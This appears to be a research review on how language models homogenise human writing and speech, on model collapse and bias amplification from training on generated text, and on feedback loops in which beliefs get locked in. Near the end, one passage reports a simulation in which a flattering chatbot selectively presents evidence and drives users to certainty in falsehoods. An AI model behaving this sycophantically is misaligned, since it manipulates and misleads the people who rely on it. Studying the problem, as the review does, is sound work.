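An experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of timing. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, using neutral instructions such as to rephrase the text or improve its grammar.

They report that rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21–50%. Across the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text in the main results, variance fell significantly in ten, fell too little to rule out chance in one, and rose by 23% in the last, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. Because variance uses squared distances, even a 50% fall brings the scores only about 29% closer to their average.

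The content mostly stayed the same. The embedding similarity between original and rewritten text was above 0.95 in 87% of cases, and four of the researchers compared 20 pairs themselves and found only minor differences.

This is good evidence that editing alone can make a collection of texts more uniform in style. The size of the effect today is less certain, because these models are several generations old and real writers can reject changes they dislike.

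### Guessing who wrote a text

Writing style also reveals something about the writer. In their second study, Sourati and colleagues collected US Congress speeches, student essays, Facebook posts and reactions to news articles, all by people whose personal traits were on record. They trained classifiers to predict those traits from the original texts, then applied the same classifiers to rewritten versions.

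The average score fell by about 6 points on a 100-point scale that balances missed cases against false alarms. The classifiers were not very good to begin with, so they lost between 36% and 85% of their advantage over chance across the six traits. For age group, the score fell from 35 to 26, when random guessing would get 24. For personality, it fell from 66 to 60, compared with 51 for guessing.

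After a language model had rewritten the texts, the classifiers more often mistook their authors for older people, men, Democrats, people with strong moral concerns or people with little empathy. A model that edits everyone's prose may therefore push it towards the style of particular groups.

The rewritten text may still contain the information. The classifiers were trained only on unedited text, and one trained on rewritten text might find other cues.

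The third study examined individual cues. In the original texts, men and women differed in how often they used words for negative emotions, and rewriting largely removed this difference. The link between religious words and a concern for moral purity stayed just as strong. But some of the reported losses are very small. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which counts as a loss only because the second figure is no longer statistically significant.

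### How much published text involves AI

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how common AI text is on the web. They drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 snapshots of the web, taken between January 2021 and July 2026, and ran them through a detection program. In the latest snapshot, the program flagged 10% of all pages, and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release, as written or substantially edited by AI.

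In 2026 the share was about 9% on .com sites, 5% on .org sites and 1% on .edu and .gov sites. The program flagged about 1% of .com pages before ChatGPT, which roughly indicates its false alarm rate. False alarms can therefore explain little of the rise on .com sites, but could account for much of the .edu and .gov figure. The Pew Research Center adds that the snapshots probably under-represent pages that require a login or payment.

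The shares are much higher in academic papers. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, use marker words, which are words that became unusually common after ChatGPT's release. Let *q* be the share of papers that contain a marker word and *p* the share expected without AI, which they estimate by extending the trend from 2018 to 2022. Even if every AI-assisted paper contained the word, the share of assisted papers would have to be at least

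(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", compared with the 33% predicted by the earlier trend. Dividing the 17-point excess by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word shows that at least 25% had help from AI. Combining many marker words raises this minimum. Holzwarth and colleagues use the highest reliable value as their estimate: 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers.

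The 89% figure includes every paper in which a model helped with any part, so it does not measure how much of the text AI wrote. In passages of equal length, signs of assistance were about twice as common in discussion sections (68%) as in descriptions of methods (32%).

The method also affects the estimate. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), which introduced the approach, found that at least 11% of that year's biomedical abstracts had been processed with a language model. The newer calculation gives 31% for the same year, but it uses a somewhat different collection of papers.

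The main uncertainty is how common the marker words would be today if nobody used AI. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) tried three assumptions about this on 207,111 papers. Their estimates of the share of 2025 papers written with such assistance ranged from 54% to about 80%, and stayed at or above 36% when they also varied other choices. Only 0.81% of that year's papers disclosed any use of a language model.

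### Editing or writing?

Neither the web detector nor the word counts can show whether a model wrote a text or edited it. Almost all the astronomers who disclosed using a model said they used it for grammar, clarity or other language editing. But people who had a model write whole sections may be less willing to admit it.

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) estimates that models processed 42% of Korean abstracts in 2025 and 72% in 2026. It also offers some evidence that authors use models for more than light polishing. In a test, light polishing did not produce the vocabulary found in the journals, but drafting or thorough rewriting could. The test used only one prompt for each scenario, so it does not settle how most authors work.

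Word counts also cannot distinguish editing by a language model from habits that writers have picked up from one. If biomedical researchers had started to write "these" more often on their own, Holzwarth and colleagues' formula would count their papers as AI-assisted. The team acknowledges this, but expects such changes to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing.

Some groups of authors now use more similar vocabulary. Before 2023, biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers used the marker words much less than papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the two groups used them about equally often. The estimated rate of AI assistance was 72% in the first group and 37% in the second. Much of the convergence therefore probably comes from authors who use AI to write in a foreign language.

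### Marker words and earlier trends

If researchers choose marker words because those words have become more common, the list is bound to show a rise. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, avoids this problem by choosing them from a model's output. He gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language, all written before ChatGPT's release, and compared its endings with the original ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'.

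Juzek then took the 20 words that the model most overused in each language and compared their frequency in news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. They became 15.1% more common on average, while words that the model and journalists had used equally often became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. The changes ranged from an 89% rise in Romanian to a 33% fall in Persian, with a 26% rise in English.

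The average rise is smaller, at 9.9%, when calculated for the top 50 words instead of the top 20. The mix of news sites in the collection also changed from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for this. In ten languages with older data, some of the words were already becoming slightly more common before 2022, so models may have accelerated an existing trend. Verbs meaning "emphasise" were among the overused words in 24 languages, but Juzek points out that this does not mean the languages are becoming more alike overall.

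The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines. Of 14,484 words, 796 surged after 2022, 71 rose and then dropped, and 199 declined. But the trend in the variety of words within a paper did not change significantly in 2022 in any discipline.

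There is no clear sign that AI made the topics of research papers converge. The average difference between two papers' vocabularies stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science, the difference had been shrinking since well before ChatGPT, as the field concentrated on subjects such as deep learning. Biomedical papers seemed to converge faster after 2022, but most of this came from standard passages about licences and authors' contributions. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, found that most changes in wording were slow and began before language models.

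These findings are compatible with those of Sourati and colleagues, who measured how much texts differ in complexity, because papers can become more alike in style while their vocabulary stays equally rich on average. But the findings make it less likely that scientists' range of topics has narrowed too. They also suggest another explanation for part of the fall in variance. Bekkerman and colleagues note that the share of different words drops as a text gets longer, and Sourati and colleagues include this share among their five measures. If texts had only become more similar in length, their scores on that measure would still have moved closer together.

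### Unscripted speech

Speech is better than writing for detecting habits people have absorbed from chatbots, because a chatbot cannot easily supply words mid-conversation. The largest study is Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues' *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. An early version used about 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other recordings, according to Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals*. Because academic speakers often read from prepared notes, which a chatbot may have helped write, the main analysis in the revised version uses only podcasts, with 737,083 hours of conversation recorded up to April 2026.

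To exclude scripted speech, the researchers first required at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute extract. They then trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech, using people's ratings of features such as filler words, hesitations and corrections. Its results matched the human ratings about 90% of the time.

Yakura and colleagues then estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT. For "delve", they took other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and weighted them so that their combined frequency followed the same path as "delve" before the launch. The later frequency of this mixture, known as a synthetic control, is the prediction. Between 13 and 18 months after the launch, "delve" was 44% more common than predicted in science and technology podcasts. It was about 30% more common in education and business podcasts, but slightly less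 common than predicted in sports podcasts.

Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common after its launch than predicted, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount. The researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the launch and found no similar rise. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT simply favours words that were already becoming fashionable.

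Some scripts probably got through the filter. If a tenth of the remaining episodes were scripted and nobody's unscripted speech had changed, "delve" would have to appear 5.4 times as often as before in the scripted episodes to produce a 44% rise. That is possible only if a large share of the scripts came from AI.

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared word use before and after 2022 in 22 million words from 17 conversational podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, five of them significantly, while "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. Overall, use of the 20 words rose by about 23%, compared with about 3% for their synonyms. A change in which podcasts were sampled cannot explain the rise, because the study used equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022.

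Yakura and colleagues also tested directly whether people pick up words from a chatbot. In an experiment with 496 people, a chatbot described pictures using one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything about its choice of words.

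The podcasts and the experiment are good evidence that some people pick up words from chatbots. However, the experiment tested memory only over a few minutes. People also copy each other's words to a similar degree, so chatbots may not be unusually influential. The podcast data do not show whether the speakers used chatbots themselves, so they cannot confirm Sourati's suggestion that chatbots affect non-users too.

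Using a few more of the words that chatbots use unusually often is a small change, and it does not show that people's opinions or ways of reasoning have become more alike.

### Avoiding words that sound like AI

Some people have instead started avoiding words associated with AI. Geng and Trotta found that "delve" and "intricate" became less common in abstracts soon after researchers identified them as signs of AI in March and April 2024. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which attracts less suspicion, kept rising. Others had attributed the fall to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta argue that it began too early for that to be the cause.

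The same reversal later appeared in speech. In the last six months of the podcast data, "delve" was 15% less common than predicted in science and technology podcasts and 35% less common in a sample across all subjects. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers avoid a word once it sounds like AI. They also note that newer GPT models use "delve" less than people do, so both may have contributed to the decline.

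The use of marker words can fall even when the use of AI does not. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to avoid four such words, it used them less often but did not drop them entirely. Authors can also delete marker words and keep the rest of the model's text. Saad and Ting estimate that the excess of marker words in AI-assisted astronomy papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026, even as the share of assisted papers grew.

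Individual writers may be changing their style too. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches journalists about AI at the Poynter Institute, says in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* that he now tries to avoid em dashes in case readers think a machine wrote his work. Even so, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as common on recently published web pages in 2026 as in 2023.

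Avoiding a model's style does not necessarily make writing more varied. In an experiment for the master's thesis *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) asked people to edit a news article so that it read more like human writing. Each edited version went to the next participant, who had to make it differ from the writing of a simulated model that had already learned the previous editors' techniques. Participants kept finding ways to do this, but the vocabulary of the texts became steadily less varied. Repeated editing may simplify a text whatever the editors' aim. But if many writers respond to AI by giving up the same words and choosing plainer ones, their writing could also become more alike.

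## Models retrained on generated text

As AI text spreads through the web and academic journals, some of it will end up in the training data of later models. Researchers study the effects by training a chain of models, each on text generated by the one before. Over successive models, rare content can disappear and a bias can grow. These problems have different causes, and adding human text does more to preserve variety than to stop a bias from growing.

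### The original experiment and the main reply

Shumailov and others (2024) made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They trained each new version of OPT-125M, a small language model, on text that the previous version had written. According to the summary in *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), most of the text became more predictable over the generations, while some passages became very improbable. Researchers call this model collapse, the progressive loss of rare content and quality in models trained on earlier models' output. Keeping a small proportion of human text in each round slowed the decline but did not stop it.

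Gerstgrasser and others (2024) replied that collapse depends on discarding the old data. When they added each model's output to the human text and all earlier generated text, several kinds of generative model did not collapse, as measured by prediction loss on held-out data.

### Losing variety by chance

Rare content is vulnerable because a random sample can miss it entirely. Suppose each model learns only from 100 texts drawn at random from the previous model's output, and reproduces their proportions perfectly. If 1% of the output is about a certain topic, the chance that none of the 100 texts mentions it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, no later model will produce the topic. A topic with a 10% share has only about one chance in 38,000 of vanishing in a single step.

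Overall variety, measured as the probability that two randomly drawn texts differ, shrinks more slowly. Two random draws from a set of 100 texts have a 1% chance of picking the same text, so variety falls by an average of 1% per generation and takes 69 generations to halve. With a million texts per generation, the average loss is one part in a million per generation.

This random loss does not favour any group. If women are 30% of the engineers in the first model's stories, their expected share is still 30% in every later generation. But each chain will drift until all the engineers are eventually women (in 30% of chains) or men (in the other 70%). Most chains would therefore seem to amplify the majority, although the average over all chains stays the same. A researcher who runs one chain can't attribute a change to a steady bias unless the change is much larger than chance would produce.

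### How much human text is enough?

The same calculation supports Gerstgrasser and others. If the first 100 human texts stay in the collection and each model adds 100 more, the collection's variety falls by an average of 0.25% in the first step, 0.11% in the second and less at each later step. The total loss never exceeds 0.65%, however long the chain.

A developer could instead discard the old data but include some new human texts in every round. With 10 human texts in each 100, variety settles about 5% below the human level, and with one it settles about a third below. The number of human texts matters more than their share. At the same 1% share, a collection of a million would include 10,000 human texts, and variety would settle 0.005% below the human level.

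Advice on how to mix real and generated data differs widely. Wang and colleagues cite Seddik and others (2024), who suggest that the amount of generated data should be exponentially smaller than the amount of real data. *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) reports newer research in which even tiny amounts of human data may prevent collapse. The difference may partly arise because a tiny share of a very large collection can still be a lot of text.

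The calculation leaves out learning errors, such as the shortfall on rare sentences that LeBrun and colleagues found. These errors can build up along a chain even when the samples are large.

### What makes a bias grow steadily

A bias grows steadily only if something pushes it in the same direction in every generation. Suppose a filter keeps 88% of generated stories about men and 80% of those about women. This multiplies the odds of a male character by 1.1 with each generation. If the first model writes about men and women equally often, men will be 72% of the characters after ten generations and 99% after 50.

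Human text limits this growth but does not prevent it. If 10% of each training set is human text with an even split, the share of men settles at 68%. If half of each set is human text, the share settles at 52%. A 10% share of human text therefore still allows a large bias to develop, although it would almost prevent the random loss of variety, even with only 100 texts per generation.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, find more generally that such a loop stays stable if each model shows about the same bias as its training data, and that a higher share of human-labelled examples makes the loop more stable.

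A model's built-in preferences can also push its output in one direction. Suppose each model learns from 100 texts, and its preferences count as ten more, eight of them about men. Starting from an even split, the share of texts about men rises to 53% after one generation. Over many generations it approaches 80%, whatever the first human texts contained, so the output ends up reflecting the models' preferences instead of the data. Ren and others (2024) study language models in this way, using the theory of iterated learning, which describes how information changes as it passes from one learner to the next.

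### Political slant over ten generations

Wang and colleagues tested whether a political slant grows in GPT-2, an early language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 American news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote continuations of passages from these articles, and the researchers joined the continuations into 1,518 new articles to train the next copy. They repeated this for ten generations and used a classifier to label the slant of each article.

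Before fine-tuning, GPT-2's articles were 47% right-leaning and 48% centrist. After fine-tuning on the balanced human articles, 53.7% were right-leaning. This share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation and then levelled off. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so the additional right-leaning articles replaced left-leaning ones.

Random sampling of 1,518 articles would typically move the share by about 3 percentage points over six generations, so it is unlikely to explain a 14-point rise. One possible cause is that the researchers used deterministic generation instead of sampling to make the results reproducible, which can exaggerate the model's existing tendencies. GPT-2's initial lean to the right could also have acted as a built-in preference.

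The text got worse as the slant grew, and by the tenth generation much of it was incoherent. One article mostly repeated the words "the president", yet the classifier gave it a 58% probability of being right-leaning. The classifier was trained on human articles, so its labels for such text mean little.

Human articles helped with both problems. When Wang and colleagues kept 10% of the real articles in every round, text quality held up and 41.9% of tenth-generation articles were right-leaning. When they accumulated all the earlier data, the figure was 42.7%. Training for longer, to make each model copy its data more closely, slowed the growth of the slant only at first and made the text worse.

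In another run, the human articles were all centrist, and the researchers again kept 10% of them in each round. Quality held up, but the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They conclude that bias can grow even when a model does not collapse. In the first version of their paper, they had concluded that human data reduces both bias amplification and model collapse.

The earlier conclusion seems better supported. If a model simply copied its training mix, adding 10% of entirely centrist text each time would raise the centrist share from 72.9% to about 90% in ten generations. By the same arithmetic, the right-leaning share in the run with balanced articles would fall from 53.7% to about 40%, close to the 41.9% observed. In both cases the output moved towards the human articles and not beyond them, so this is not amplification relative to the original training text. The close match may be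 partly luck, since each condition had only one chain.

Wang and colleagues also argue that bias and collapse have separate causes inside the model. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed along with the slant, 1,033 had weights that changed along with text quality, and 389 were in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 363 neurons by chance. The overlap therefore fits separate causes, but it would be about the same size if many of the correlations were accidental.

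### Gender stereotypes in generated biographies

A newer experiment gives better evidence that a bias can grow faster than quality declines. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 occupations, and then for five rounds on generated biographies.

The model produced these biographies either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, so that about half of the text was still human-written, or by writing a new one after seeing three human-written examples. In some runs each round trained the same model further, while in others each round started again from an earlier copy.

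To measure bias, the researchers gave the model human biographies and asked it to choose between the right occupation and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each occupation, they subtracted the percentage of women whose occupation it identified correctly from the same percentage for men. The gender gap is the root mean square of these differences, in percentage points. They also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

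The table compares the results after four rounds. All the runs started with a gap of 13.2 and an MMLU score of 42.1%.

| Training text | Starting point of each round | Gender gap | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | Previous model | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Continued biographies | Previous model | 20.4 | 33.8% |
| New biographies | Previous model | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| Continued biographies | Earlier copy | 18.3 | 39.3% |
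| New biographies | Earlier copy | 19.7 | 39.4% |

In the first two rows, general knowledge declined by about the same amount with human text as with continued biographies, probably because the model kept training only on biographies. The gender gap grew only with the generated text, so something in that text strengthened the bias independently of the general decline.

The change mostly followed stereotypes. After the same model had been trained on continued biographies for all five rounds, it correctly chose "lawyer" over "paralegal" 49 points more often for male lawyers than for female ones, up from 21 points. It correctly chose "nurse" over "physician" 43 points more often for female nurses than for male ones, up from 9 points. These two occupations account for about two thirds of the increase in the overall measure, so the effect was much less general than one would infer from the average.

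Proskurina and colleagues say that the bias grew while language modelling stayed comparatively stable, citing an improvement in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, from 16.1 to 10.6. But they measured it on each round's own training text, which may have become easier to predict. Perplexity also improved in Wang and colleagues' experiment while the articles turned into nonsense. The MMLU scores show a clear loss of ability in most runs.

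The best example of bias growing without such a loss is the first round of continued biographies in the runs that restarted from an earlier copy. The gap rose from 13.2 to 17.5 while the MMLU score stayed at 42%. In later rounds the gap moved between 14.2 and 18.3 with no steady trend, so this looks more like a single increase than a bias that compounds.

In the run that trained the same model on entirely new biographies, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model's MMLU score was no better than guessing. Bias can therefore stop growing, or seem to shrink, as a model gets worse at the task used to measure it.

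In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained successive image generators and classifiers on the pictures and labels their predecessors produced. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared completely. Choosing training batches that represented every group reduced the unfairness, which suggests that selection can also counteract a bias.

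### Knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024) introduced the term "knowledge collapse" for the possibility that people will increasingly get their information through AI systems that convey only a shrinking part of human knowledge. This could happen even if no model ever trained on generated text, because people might stop looking for what these systems leave out.

In October 2026, news reports such as Cawley's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (2026) warned that a "vicious cycle" could lead to such a collapse. The research behind them appears to be *What and Whose Knowledge?* by Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), which the University of Copenhagen had publicised a week earlier.

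Wright and colleagues gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics. They used a language model to split the answers into 70 million separate claims, then grouped claims with the same meaning. They measured variety with Hill–Shannon diversity, which is the exponential of the entropy of the groups' shares. A set of answers containing four claims in equal proportions scores 4, but the score falls to about 2.6 if one claim makes up 70% and the others 10% each. The researchers also adjusted for the fact that larger samples contain more rare claims.

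*AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports that every model tested gave less varied information than the top 40 pages from a Google search. GPT-5, the most varied model, scored at least 18.7% below Google. Giving models web pages to draw on made their answers more varied. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

But variety had increased over the previous three years in most of the model families. Generated text was spreading on the web during the same period, so a dominant feedback loop would probably have reduced variety. A loop may still exist, because improvements in training could have hidden its effect. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) still finds that leading models often repeat a small set of standard answers when many others are valid.

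Wright and colleagues did not retrain any models on generated answers or measure what users learned. Few people read 40 search results, so someone who opens one page may see no more variety than someone who reads one chatbot answer. The larger risk is that many chatbot users will read similar answers, whereas people who search may choose different pages.

### How developers' training data differs

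Developers can keep older collections and add to them, as Gerstgrasser and others did, rather than replace human text with the latest model's output. They may also use far more text than experiments do. Olmo 3's base model learned from about three million times as much text as Proskurina and colleagues' human biographies contained. At that scale, random loss should matter little except for the rarest content, and the main concerns are learning errors and any consistent bias in what developers collect or keep.

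Generated text on the web also comes from many models, and people choose and edit what they publish. If several models were each retrained only on their own output, all would lose variety, but they would tend to lose different things. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) proposes using a variety of models as protection. The overlap Jiang and colleagues found between commercial models limits how much this can help now.

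Filtering can remove bad text only if the filter can detect it. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Guo and others (2024), who retrained Llama-7B on generated news summaries. Choosing the best summaries with an ideal selector worked better than choosing at random, but filtering with an ordinary classifier did not help. Taori and Hashimoto mention a different approach, in which Google researchers began watermarking machine translations to keep them out of later training data.

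Checking answers for accuracy would not necessarily prevent bias. A filter could accept only accurate biographies and still keep more of those about men. People can also introduce bias when they publish the outputs they like best, since their preferences affect which outputs are selected.

Post-training is the closest match to a laboratory chain, because developers deliberately train models on other models' answers. Olmo 3's Think model lost most of its variety at that stage, but that example covers only one generation of training on model output.

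Developers also change their data and methods between models, so a bias need not keep moving in the same direction. The gender skew of the OLMo base models, for example, appears to have reversed between versions. For biases to compound as Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe, feedback would have to keep pushing them in the same direction despite all these changes.

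## ChatGPT conversation logs and the lock-in hypothesis

The retraining experiments involved no users, and most of the experiments on users involved systems that did not learn from them. Qiu and colleagues tried to study how models and users influence each other. They hypothesise that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority and then learn them again, until one set of beliefs dominates the population and new evidence can hardly dislodge it. They call this state lock-in and look for it in a mathematical model, a simulation and a year of ChatGPT conversations.

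### Counting the same evidence twice

In the mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown quantity, such as the average effect of a medicine. At each step, every participant takes a new measurement that is right on average but contains a random error. The users tell only the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines this with its own measurements and reports the result to everyone.

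Confidence here means precision, which is one divided by the variance of a belief. A participant with 20 equally good measurements has twice the precision of one with 10. Participants who receive a report multiply its precision by a number that represents trust, then add the result to the precision of their own measurements. The AI's trust in each user is λ₁, and each user's trust in the AI is λ₂. A value of 1 means taking a report at face value, and 0 means ignoring it.

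The participants go wrong by treating every report as independent evidence. A user's measurement goes to the AI and comes back inside the AI's report, where the user counts it as fresh support. The user then reports more confidence, and the AI counts the same measurement again. Each round trip multiplies the weight of existing opinion by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, and Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in occurs when

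(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Above this threshold, the probability that beliefs converge on the truth is zero. At or below it, they converge on the truth with certainty. (The theorem's wording refers to each participant's private average, which always approaches the truth. The proof is about the combined belief, which is the reading that makes sense.)

With 101 participants and trust of 0.12 each way, the product is 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44. Old opinion gains 44% in weight with every round trip, while new measurements arrive at a constant rate. By step 50, each user is about 30 times as confident as all the group's measurements together would justify. With trust of 0.08, the product is 0.64, so old opinion loses 36% of its weight with every round trip. A user's confidence then settles at about three times what the user's own measurements support, and new evidence continues to correct the user's opinion.

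The theorem guarantees that the locked-in belief is not exactly right, but it may be close. In the example with 1.44, a measurement has about six times the weight of one taken ten steps later, so the final belief depends mainly on the early measurements. These come from 100 users whose errors mostly cancel, so the group's final error is typically only about 4% of the usual error in a single measurement. Lock-in is more dangerous if the early measurements share a bias, as they would if everyone had learned from the same mistaken textbook, or if the truth later changes, because the group would then be unable to correct itself.

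### What the threshold depends on

The result holds only if people fail to discount shared sources. Users who knew how much of the AI's report came from their own earlier statements could subtract that part, which would weaken the feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues think this failure is realistic, because people tend to see chatbots as objective third parties and developers treat human ratings as if models had not influenced them.

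The assumption that participants add up confidence also matters. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analyse a similar loop in which people take averages instead. Each person's new belief is a weighted average of other people's beliefs and the AI's output. The weights sum to one, so giving the AI more weight means giving other people less. Beliefs always settle on a consensus, and the question is how far it lies from the simple average of what everyone knew at the start.

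In the main case, a majority and a minority each listen mostly to their own group. If the AI adjusts quickly to current opinion, almost no way of weighting the two groups in its training data reliably improves on having no AI. If it adjusts slowly, some weightings do. A fast AI learns from opinions that its recent answers have shaped, and those opinions already give the majority too much influence. When the majority is twice the size of the minority and both rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes the consensus worse. Favouring the minority helps only when the groups are moderately separated. Feedback can therefore still distort what people believe when confidence cannot grow without limit, but the threshold is now a speed of updating rather than a level of trust multiplied by the number of users.

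The number of users is the most doubtful part of the original threshold. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 each way would be enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that the condition does not automatically hold for large groups, because people scale down their trust as a group grows, so a poll of five million may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. Suppose the AI divides a total trust of 1 equally among its users. Then (*N* − 1)λ₁ is 1 for any number of users, and lock-in occurs only if λ₂ exceeds 1, which means users trust the AI more than themselves.

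An extension of the theorem allows trust to differ between users and to change slowly over time, as long as the product of the two kinds of trust, summed over all users, stays above 1 by a fixed margin. Nobody has measured either kind of trust for a real chatbot, so the theorem shows that lock-in is possible but not whether real chatbots and their users are above the threshold.

Telling users about the problem may not be enough to prevent it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a single, perfectly rational user talking to a flattering chatbot. In each round the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot would pass one on at random, but the flattering one makes whichever claim best supports what the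 user just said, whether or not it is true.

When the chatbot always flattered, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of a falsehood within 100 rounds. When it flattered in only a tenth of its replies, the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might flatter them also helped only partly. The users did not become more alike, since some grew certain of the truth and others of its opposite. Chandra and colleagues therefore describe how one person can grow confident in a falsehood, rather than how a whole population settles on one belief.

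Another possible remedy is to train models to recognise repeated evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested models trained to give less weight to reports derived from earlier ones. In each of three simulated rounds, an AI's report returned with one to three human retellings that added no evidence. There could be more retellings when the AI was more confident. Training reduced the resulting drift and errors by an average of 65–77% in one family of models and 79–91% in another. However, the simulation used fixed formulas for human behaviour, and a real developer would first have to identify which texts are retellings.

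### One hundred agents and an authority

For their simulation, Qiu and colleagues replaced the numbers with opinions in plain English. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 agents and also the authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum:

- whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016;
- whether population decline is good for future generations;
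- whether Citizens United, a Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics;
- whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after a cancer diagnosis.

In each round, the authority received an agent's belief and beliefs from the rest of the group, and replied with its own. The agent then restated its belief in under ten words, following an instruction about how much to trust the authority. A larger model scored every belief from 0 to 1, with opposing statements at the two ends. On the Ginsburg topic, the agents began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9. On all four topics the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and the result held in eight runs.

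Whether a position counts as "extreme" depends on how the scale is built. The Ginsburg scale runs from the view that her refusal to retire was catastrophic to the view that it was a personal choice that does not diminish her legacy, which is hardly radical. The instructions also pushed agents away from the middle by requiring an unambiguous stance and forbidding them to call the issue complex.

A larger doubt is how much of the convergence comes from GPT-4.1 nano itself. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of agents discuss 12 topics and estimated what moved their opinions. For most of the six models they tested, the strongest influence was a pull towards the model's default view of the topic, followed by the other agent's arguments. Most of the movement happened in the first round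 or two. When they fine-tuned a model on strongly opinionated messages about climate change, the opinion its agents converged on shifted accordingly.

If the same pull acts on all 100 agents, they will converge whether or not the authority learns from them. One of Qiu and colleagues' side experiments suggests that this happens. In it, the agents followed Bayes' rule, and only the authority was a language model. The agents began with beliefs centred on a 50% chance that Barack Obama was a good president, and ended very confident that the chance was 89%. Their starting beliefs were balanced and Bayes' rule favoured neither answer, so the upward push probably came from the language model.

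The published transcripts also support this. In one, an agent believes that Ginsburg's pride damaged her legacy, and the five group beliefs shown to the authority are mixed. The authority replies that staying on the Court reflected resilience and dedication, and the agent adopts this view at once, although its trust is only "slightly elevated". In another, the authority calls the decision a complex balance, but the agent's next prompt contains the false claim that the authority agrees it was selfish. The agent then holds its view more firmly, citing the authority's confirmation. This looks like a processing error, and it is unclear how common such errors were.

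The eight runs varied the topic and the starting beliefs. A better comparison would remove the feedback loop by hiding the group's beliefs from the authority, and would use different models for different agents. If opinions still converged as fast, feedback would not be the cause of the convergence.

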